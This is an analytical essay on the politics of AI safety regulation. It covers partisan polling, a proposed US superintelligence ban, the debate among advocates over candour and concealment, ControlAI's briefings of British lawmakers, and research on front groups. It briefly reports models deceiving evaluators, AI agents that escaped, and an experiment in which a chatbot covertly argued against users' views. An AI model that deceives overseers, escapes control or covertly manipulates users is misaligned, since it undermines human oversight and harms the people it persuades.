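Climate change was not always a party issue. George H. W. Bush promised to act on it in his 1988 presidential campaign. In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and nearly as many Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 62% in early 2007 to 35% in October 2009, while 75% of Democrats saw it in the October survey.

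Party leaders' cues help explain the timing. In autumn 1997 the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign and found that overall opinion hardly changed, but Democrats and Republicans moved apart. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, in *Party Cues in the News* (2021), concluded from decades of news coverage that Republican voters were reacting largely to Democratic leaders. Other researchers put more weight on the fossil fuel industry's long effort to cast doubt on the science.

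Compromise on climate then became politically risky for Republicans. In 2008 their presidential candidate, John McCain, supported a cap on emissions. The next year only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to create one, and the Senate never voted on it. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a conservative South Carolina congressman who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary runoff with 29% of the vote. Inglis had also voted for the 2008 bank rescue, so climate was not the only reason he lost.

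### What the polls show about AI

The AI Policy Institute called party differences "negligible" in its June 2026 survey of likely voters. That is fair for most of the survey's questions about rules, but not for all its results.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards over no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| Formal review before release | 64% | 66% |
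| National-security testing by the government | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% |
| No local data centre over one without AI rules | 63% | 49% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 61% | 52% |

The institute calls the 11-point difference on export controls the widest in the survey, but the difference on the data centre question is 14 points. Republicans were about as willing as Democrats to regulate AI but less willing to ban a data centre outright.

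Other polls on AI rules mostly agree. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 58% of Americans wanted strict government regulation of AI, with no party divide. But another AI Policy Institute poll, reported in Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, found that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal review of advanced models. Republicans gave almost the same answer in both of the institute's polls, so nearly all of the difference between the two polls came from Democrats.

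Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans are, a reversal from 2023. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. The parties were level by June 2025, and Roser puts the figures for June 2026 at 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats.

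The partisan gap is wider on some other questions. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports that 50% of Democratic workers and 32% of Republican workers worried about losing their job or hours to AI. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov ran its poll in late September, days after Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown and President Trump had dismissed such warnings. Their statements may have widened the gap, but YouGov's different question and opt-in panel may also have contributed.

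Both findings can be true because the questions measure different things. A person can look forward to AI and still want it tested. The AI Policy Institute's survey found both patterns in the same people, with a nine-point gap between the parties in concern and a five-point gap on mandatory standards. Among its Republicans, 77% chose mandatory standards but only 52% were more concerned than excited, so at least a quarter chose standards without feeling that way.

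The agreement on rules may be fragile, though, because pollsters usually describe a rule without naming the politicians who support it. They could test the agreement better by telling a random half of respondents that Trump or Sanders supports the rule. Trust in the regulator already seems to depend on who is president. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats were still more doubtful than Republicans a year later.

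The parties may divide most easily over jobs. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Those who expected AI to replace workers tended to favour restrictions, while optimists preferred retraining. These beliefs followed existing political divisions, so advocates who use job losses to recruit people to a campaign about catastrophic risk may attract more Democrats than Republicans.

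### The cues now coming from leaders

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, released the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would:

- ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity;
- ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions;
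- pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has issued safety rules;
- require developers to submit plans before they build a model and get approval before they release it to the public;
- direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. But researchers have caught existing models deceiving evaluators in tests, so a court that read the clause on precursor traits literally might apply it to models now in use.

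Sanders wants candidates to campaign on the issue and has told them to "start talking about it now" (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). That could make more voters care about superintelligence, but it also marks a ban as a progressive cause. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the ban's sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

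Trump mostly signals the opposite. Basu sums up his position as "all gas, no brakes", and the day before Sanders and Casar released their bill, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. But he called AI dangerous in 2024, and in September 2026 he signed the voluntary safety accord with the leading companies. A Republican voter looking to him for a position on mandatory testing could find support for either answer.

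Other Republicans openly favour limits. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump's effort to override state laws and proposed an AI "bill of rights", which failed. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best. Senator Josh Hawley and the Republican sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also want binding rules, though not the same ones. As long as Republican leaders disagree in public, their voters have no party line to follow. On climate, Republican leaders largely stopped disagreeing in public within a few years.

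### What advocates could do about it

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that people who work on AI safety should stop campaigning on anything else. It compares them to an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035 but keeps posting about zoning, which would make listeners wonder how real the threat was. The essay accepts that AI safety is political, because treaties and controls on computing power need governments, but argues that "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East, puts off people who might otherwise agree about AI. It recommends that safety organisations stay nonpartisan and cultivate champions in both parties, and that their public figures keep other causes private.

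The essay attributes part of the party divide to climate activists' many causes. But the gap was already wide by 2008, before the Green New Deal tied climate policy to jobs and health care in 2019. Which politicians led the cause probably mattered more, as did opposition from industries that stood to lose money. Avoiding other issues, such as zoning, would not have prevented either. Still, following the essay's advice to avoid other causes requires little sacrifice, except from people who see AI and their other causes as parts of one problem. The advice also conflicts with any broad alliance that asks AI safety groups to campaign for labour or copyright laws in return for support.

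*Making a conservative case for alignment*, published in late 2024 by AE Studio, a company that does AI safety research, argues for appealing to conservatives. It presents preventing an AI catastrophe as a way to preserve civilisation and keep American technology under American control. (Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend.) The company had surveyed alignment researchers and members of the related effective altruism movement, and more than 98% did not call themselves conservative. Its staff had spent months meeting Republican lawmakers and aides, and reported that many became interested once they understood how little engineers know about what happens inside an AI model. The staff advised the field to recruit real conservatives rather than people pretending to be conservative.

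The company mainly asked for a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and it disclosed that it does this kind of research itself. Republicans who welcome research money may not accept a law that slows companies down. An appeal to beat China could also make it harder to win support for a treaty, although a commenter noted that Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union.

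The AI Policy Institute's figures only modestly support this approach. National-security testing had the support of 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats, but 72% of Republicans supported ordinary safety testing before release. The wording and the proposals differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, in this survey the security label was associated with a wider party gap and no extra Republican support.

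Other advocates would rather work through one party. A commenter on the single-issue essay called the refusal to join the left one of the AI safety community's "biggest missed chances". The commenter argued that people on the left already distrust AI companies, while the right mostly wants to help industry and the military. The essay's author replied that many on the left doubt AI will be powerful at all, and that Republicans would be in power until at least 2028, even if the midterms changed things somewhat.

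### What the new Congress makes possible

Democrats' midterm victory makes the one-party approach more attractive than it was a year ago. Their leaders will control committees from January 2027, so they will be able to hold hearings, demand documents and decide which bills get a vote. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the party thinks AI's rapid growth requires action.

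But Democrats can't enact a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature. If he vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even after gaining more than 40 House seats, Democrats are far short of those numbers. A ban on superintelligence therefore has almost no chance before 2029 unless Trump or a large number of Republicans change their minds.

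Climate policy also shows that a party controlling Congress and the presidency can pass some laws alone. In 2022 Democrats passed large clean-energy subsidies without any Republican votes, through a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster. Republicans repealed many of those subsidies in 2025. The budget procedure covers only taxes and spending, so Democrats probably couldn't use it to require audits or ban a kind of AI. People who expect dangerous systems within a few years also have good reason not to wait for a Democratic president.

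A law in 2027 or 2028 therefore needs Republican support, which favours campaigning on a single issue and using arguments that conservatives already find convincing. Testing and incident reporting are more promising than a ban. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, who sees support in both parties for safety requirements and perhaps for independent testing. The midterms made Republican partners harder to find, since most of the Republicans Public First backed in competitive races lost. Democrats could also attach a modest rule to a spending or defence bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto.

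Democrats also have a reason not to compromise. If they send Trump a strict bill that he is certain to veto, they will have an issue for the 2028 campaign, and voters will see more clearly than ever which party wants limits on AI.

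## Open advocacy compared with covert campaigning

AI safety advocates have to decide how much to tell whichever party they work with. Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence can ask a legislator for one, or can talk about deepfakes and bioweapons and save the ban for later. In open advocacy, campaigners state who is paying, why they care and what they ultimately want, while in covert campaigning they hide at least one of these.

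### What a campaign can hide

Campaigns that hide their sponsor often work through a front group, an organisation that appears independent but that an undisclosed interest runs or funds. A campaign can also name its sponsor but hide its motive. If people who mainly fear extinction campaign against chatbots on the grounds of protecting children, parents may not realise that their allies have a different priority. A campaign can also hide its final goal, for example by asking for audits and denying that it wants a ban when it does.

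All campaigners choose what to stress, usually after testing messages, and they can do so without hiding anything. One test is how they would answer a direct question. Suppose an advocate who wants to stop superintelligence talks to a farmer about data centres, and the farmer asks about that wider goal. The advocate has only chosen an emphasis if they admit to it, but denying it would be a lie. Leicht's "mild alibi reservations" about a preemption deal fail this test, because an ally who asked about them would get a misleading answer.

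The test is easy to pass, though, because few farmers have heard enough about superintelligence to ask about it. Most of the argument among AI safety advocates is about this kind of silence, which leaves the listener with the wrong idea even though nobody says anything false.

### The case for saying it outright

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, take the strictest position in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had met many people who privately thought that AI progress should stop but considered a stop infeasible. In public, these people asked for something milder and avoided mentioning a stop for fear of losing credibility. Leahy and Alfour call this lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the intention.

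Leahy and Alfour's practical complaint is that each person's silence makes it harder for everyone else to be honest. If ten experts want AI development to stop and eight of them talk only about bioweapons, a legislator who meets all ten will conclude that the other two are eccentric. Leahy and Alfour write that people had often told them they were a minority voice even within AI safety. They blame this partly on the field's public enthusiasm for responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. Dario Amodei had used such a policy to present a moratorium as an extreme position.

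Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues in the institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed by a belief, and treat it as embarrassing too. They also notice when a remedy is far too small for the danger. Soares thinks SB 1047 had this problem, since someone who believed that AI might kill everyone would hardly respond by asking companies for annual reports. (The bill also had other requirements, including the ability to shut a model down.) Senator Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance described regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry, which Soares takes as a sign that they had never heard the real concern.

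Soares recounts a dinner with an elected official. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest claim was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that the process could start in as little as three years.

Soares also offers the endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people in AI policy would have predicted a worse response to a book with that title. Soares also reports that famous people who got an unexpected email mostly didn't answer, and that most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised the book in private. Endorsing a book is much less risky for a retired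 official than sponsoring a bill is for a member of Congress.

Alfour has since argued that most AI policy organisations misunderstand what holds them back. In Alfour's view, they protect their respectability because they worry about persuading politicians, but most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the argument that it could cause extinction. Alfour thinks persuasion is the easy part, because nobody wants to die, and that advocates need to get a legislator's attention, explain the danger and suggest something the legislator can do.

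### The case for discretion

Some of the people Leahy and Alfour accused replied that they had not hidden anything. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop responsible scaling policies, wrote that he often said the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly, though he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Ryan Greenblatt objected that many of the accused didn't believe what the essay attributed to them. He said they thought that good regulation could greatly reduce the risk without a full stop, and that pausing only the training of larger models might not help much. If Greenblatt is right, some of the people who seemed to be hiding their views actually disagreed with the essay.

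Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks experts should say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, but he doesn't think they must all endorse a pause, since a pause done badly might be bad policy. Many advocates could accept this position. He added that he would press a button to stop progress towards AGI for 50 years if he had one. Others objected to the definition of lying, arguing that someone who doesn't mention taking iron supplements leaves most acquaintances with a false belief, but nobody calls that a lie. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour rejects the reply that lies of omission are not really lies.

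*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a conversation between two insiders, habryka and OliviaJ, is the fullest discussion of where tact becomes concealment. Both dislike concealment, but OliviaJ had become more sympathetic to it after moving to Washington. OliviaJ had heard of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they brought up extinction, and congressional staff had warned that the subject would be poorly received. Explaining how AI might take over also takes a long time, and a meeting may last only twenty minutes. An adviser who recommends a rule against AI-assisted bioweapons can give a true and sufficient reason without mentioning extinction. Like Leicht, OliviaJ also worried that drawing the public into the debate would crowd it with other concerns.

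Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accepted most of this but objected to people asking others to help them hide things. He had often heard of people in Washington who recruited fellow believers into important policy jobs, told them to keep quiet about how well they knew each other, and punished those who didn't. OliviaJ had received similar requests and disliked having to choose between honesty and loyalty. Habryka feared that officials who discovered a close-knit group that had hidden its connections would assume the worst about all its members.

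Habryka based this view on FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading donor to effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. He had also lobbied Washington for favourable rules while running a huge fraud. Habryka argued that, after this, the public had good reason to want to know who was connected to whom.

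Shortly before the conversation, Politico published articles exposing the effective altruist network in Washington. OliviaJ was glad, and thought the exposure had so far done very little to block anyone's work. If so, this supports openness, because the people who hid their ties overestimated the harm of admitting them. It also suggests that exposure is not always as disastrous as Habryka feared, at least when the secret is fairly dull.

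When a senator asked at a 2023 hearing how worried people should be about apocalyptic risks from AI and how soon they might arrive, Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, said "I don't know". Habryka considered this evasive because he assumed that Matheny took the danger seriously. Another reader who watched the recording first thought Matheny was only expressing uncertainty about timing, but later agreed that he seemed to have deliberately avoided discussing the risk. Readers still disagreed about whether to call that lying or only hiding.

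A commenter in *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* defends concealment more bluntly, arguing that politics as it now works requires some deception, or at least leaving out inconvenient evidence. The AI industry's lobbyists presumably leave things out too, but a company can be vague about its beliefs and still have money to offer. AI safety advocates depend heavily on officials trusting their claims about a danger that officials can't check for themselves.

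### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The campaign group ControlAI has tried the blunt approach on a large scale, but it hid its sponsor at first. In October 2023 it campaigned anonymously against responsible scaling policies and hired a truck that circled Parliament Square playing clips of Christiano and Sam Altman describing the danger. A colleague of Christiano's complained in the comments on Leahy and Alfour's essay, which demanded honesty and came from Conjecture. By then ControlAI's website had only just named its director, Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture. Habryka said Alfour had once pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, to protect relations with that company, although OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture.

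ControlAI then ran short campaigns, including one against deepfakes. Habryka later accused the group of exaggerating that problem to slow AI down, and Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. Since late 2024 the group has followed its Direct Institutional Plan, which Alfour devised. Staff draft policies against superintelligence, explain the danger to everyone involved in making law, and ask each of them to take a public position.

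In Britain, this meant asking politicians to sign a statement. It cites experts who want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, warns that superintelligence would "compromise national and global security", and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. According to García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the staffers and MPs who first saw the statement said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept it.

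Leticia García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them to politicians in person and the rest to their staff. She found that a politician's party made little difference to the meeting, and that a background in computing or experience of a problem such as climate change mattered more. She made it a rule never to alter her message for a particular party, because politicians tell each other what they have heard. She also learned to bring a specific request. One parliamentarian interrupted her to point out that they could "go home very aware and still not know what to do".

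By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, contrary to the prediction that nobody would. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports these figures and finds that nearly half of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting.

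It is less clear how impressive the total is. The assessment by lgonza and a co-author compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. Both writers disclose that they belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found. Their ranking depends on counting peers and members of devolved legislatures. On their figures, the comparison looks different for MPs, who have the most power over legislation.

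| Campaign | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, superintelligence | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour, climate and nature bill | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, EU referendum | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask, climate law | 412 | about 42 | 9.8 | 10–20 |

ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour, and much more slowly than the other two. If peers are included, it recruited 5.8 parliamentarians a month, against Zero Hour's 3.7. It also had a harder subject, because hardly any politician anywhere had signed a warning about extinction from AI, whereas climate change was familiar and most voters already wanted a referendum on the EU when the People's Pledge began. These monthly rates may overstate ControlAI's pace, because they assume it campaigned for 16 months. García Martínez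 dates the first requests for support to September 2024, which would make it about 20.

García Martínez also reports that support began to spread on its own after the first 40 or 50 signatures. Politicians started introducing their colleagues to the campaign, but the count doesn't show a clear acceleration. The campaign passed 100 supporters by early December 2025, then took five more months to reach 125. That is about five a month, slightly slower than before. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the number at "more than 125".

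Critics also question how much a signature means. One looked up five of the MPs and found that only one had said anything about superintelligence, while the others had talked about deepfakes or data centres, or had not mentioned AI. Supporters' aims also vary. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who helps lead the campaign, told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. Another critic pointed out that signing a statement is easy for a politician, but a law that stops companies from earning a great deal of money will have powerful opponents. Alfour replies that harder requests would follow the campaign, which was meant to prove that politicians would discuss extinction.

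In March 2026, MPs from three parties proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in Britain. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill would create criminal offences, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories included 15 former ministers.

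The letter is better evidence than the original statement because its signatories asked for a ban instead of unspecified regulation. It suggests that many of the politicians who signed the statement would go further, although the two lists may not overlap completely. But the government said the bill was not the right approach, and backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). That is close to ControlAI's language but well short of its policy. He might have said the same without any briefings, after a year of escaped AI agents.

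The campaign's results also don't show that bluntness worked better than tact would have. Nobody gave a random half of the MPs a milder briefing about bioweapons, so there is no comparison group for the conversion rate of nearly half. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI are also more likely than others to be worried already. ControlAI is still small compared with the industry. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI, which has concentrated on backbenchers.

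ControlAI is now repeating the method abroad. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, according to ControlAI (2026). Its website, *Superintelligent AI*, now gives a total of more than 400 lawmakers in four countries and lists more than 30 Canadian supporters. The United States will be a harder test of the method because members of Congress have to consider super PACs.

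### What happens when people discover a front group

Researchers have studied hidden sponsors more carefully than hidden motives. For *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (2007), Michael Pfau and colleagues showed people messages from groups whose public-spirited names hid the companies behind them. The messages moved opinion in the companies' favour. When the researchers revealed the deception, opinion turned against the sponsors. Warning people about front groups beforehand made the messages less effective.

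Campaign advertisements show a similar pattern. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found that an attack by an unknown group worked better than the same attack by a candidate, but telling viewers who the group's donors were removed that advantage. Many super PACs have bland names because such names help a campaign, but they help only while people don't know who is paying.

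Exposure can also hurt groups that did nothing wrong. In *Poisoning the Well* (2023), Edward Walker and Andrew Le found that people who learned that a local advocacy group was a front also trusted other advocacy groups less. This creates a collective action problem, because a group that hides its sponsor gets the benefit if it goes undetected, while other groups share the damage if it is exposed. A genuine parents' group could lose credibility because another group, on either side of the debate, lied about its funding.

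These experiments probably exaggerate the risk to the deceiver, because the researchers always revealed the deception, and did so immediately. A real deception may be exposed too late to change the outcome. In 2018 the New Orleans city council approved a gas power plant after hearings at which paid actors had posed as local supporters. A contractor for the utility, Entergy, had arranged their attendance. Entergy said it had not known about the payments. The council later fined the company $5 million but let its approval stand, and Entergy built the plant.

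Whether hiding a campaign's sponsor improves its chances depends on how long the secret has to last. Suppose an open campaign has a 30% chance of success. Hiding the sponsor raises this to 40% if the secret holds, but cuts it to 10% if the truth comes out before the decision. If *q* is the chance of exposure, the covert campaign succeeds with probability 0.4(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q*, which is below 30% when *q* is more than one third. With a 10% risk of exposure each year, hiding the sponsor would help a one-year campaign but hurt a four-year one, because the risk over four years is 34%.

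The numbers are invented, but short and long campaigns do differ. Entergy needed one vote, whereas AI safety advocates who want a treaty need officials to believe them for many years, while reporters and well-funded opponents look for reasons to doubt them. The calculation also leaves out the damage to other groups and the moral objection to deceiving people about something that might kill them.

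### Hidden persuasion by a chatbot

A November 2026 experiment with 3,160 people directly compared covert and open persuasion by a chatbot rather than by campaign groups (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). The chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved opinion by 21 points.

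The two treatments differed in more than honesty, so the result doesn't prove that honesty persuades people 21 times as well. The open chatbot spent a whole conversation on the policy, while the covert one had to wait for the subject to come up and then work in its case. Much of the gap may be due to people hearing more arguments from the open chatbot. A cleaner test would give everyone the same arguments at the same length and tell only a random half who was behind them and why.

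The experiment also differs from the choice that AI safety advocates face. Its subjects were chatbot users, not legislators, and they already had views on the economic policy it tested. An advocate who talks about bioweapons and keeps quiet about extinction is still arguing openly for something. The result also doesn't show what people do when they find out about hidden arguments. But it is evidence against small doses of hidden argument adding up over time to a large change of mind, as a covert campaigner might hope.

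### Charges of hidden funding

Each side in the American fight over AI accuses the other of hiding something. Critics of AI safety say its donors built a false grassroots movement on the right. Critics of the industry point out that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, which does not require companies to name their owners in public filings. The same three questions apply to both sides: who the sponsor is, what the motive is, and what the final goal is.

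The charge against the safety donors is mainly about sponsorship. Conservative groups that oppose the AI industry reject the description. Humans First, for example, calls itself a grassroots organisation. Alex McCoy has spoken openly to a reporter about the group's hope of joining different grievances into one alliance.

Outside money alone would not make such a movement fake. Unions and churches also have wealthy supporters, and polls found that about half of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, regardless of who was paying the organisers. Calling the movement fake would be fair if donors chose the demands, hid their role and presented the result as spontaneous. Members could judge whether this had happened if each group published its large donors and said who decides its policy. Many of these groups are political nonprofits that don't have to do either, but those that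 keep their donors secret have little reason to complain when opponents guess who the donors are.

Leading the Future's case is different because its largest donors and main aim are already public. The Delaware companies make it harder to trace how the money is spent. A super PAC has to report which companies it pays, but generally not whom those companies pay in turn, so voters may not be able to find out who produced an advertisement or what it cost.

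The network's defenders could answer that this is legal and that consultants have reasons to keep their clients private. Donald Trump's 2020 campaign gave a similar defence when the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, accused it of hiding hundreds of millions of dollars in spending behind an intermediary. The campaign said that it had reported its payments as the law required and that the arrangement saved money. The Federal Election Commission deadlocked over the complaint and dismissed it. But legality is a low standard, and it would also excuse an AI safety donor who secretly funded a conservative group.

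The industry network's more serious concealment is that its nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't name its donors, so the public can't tell who is paying for its advertising. Public First Action, on the other side, can also legally keep its donors secret. To its credit, Anthropic chose to announce its first gift to the group, but that announcement doesn't identify the group's other donors.

AI safety groups are less open about their motives. Viewers of the advertisements against Lori Trahan could not have guessed that the organisation behind them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, works mainly on frontier AI. The organisation is not a front group, and it may sincerely care about suicide and civil rights. But a constituent who later read the bill would have had reason to feel misled, and Trahan's colleagues in Congress, whose votes the group will need, could also compare the bill with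 the advertisements.
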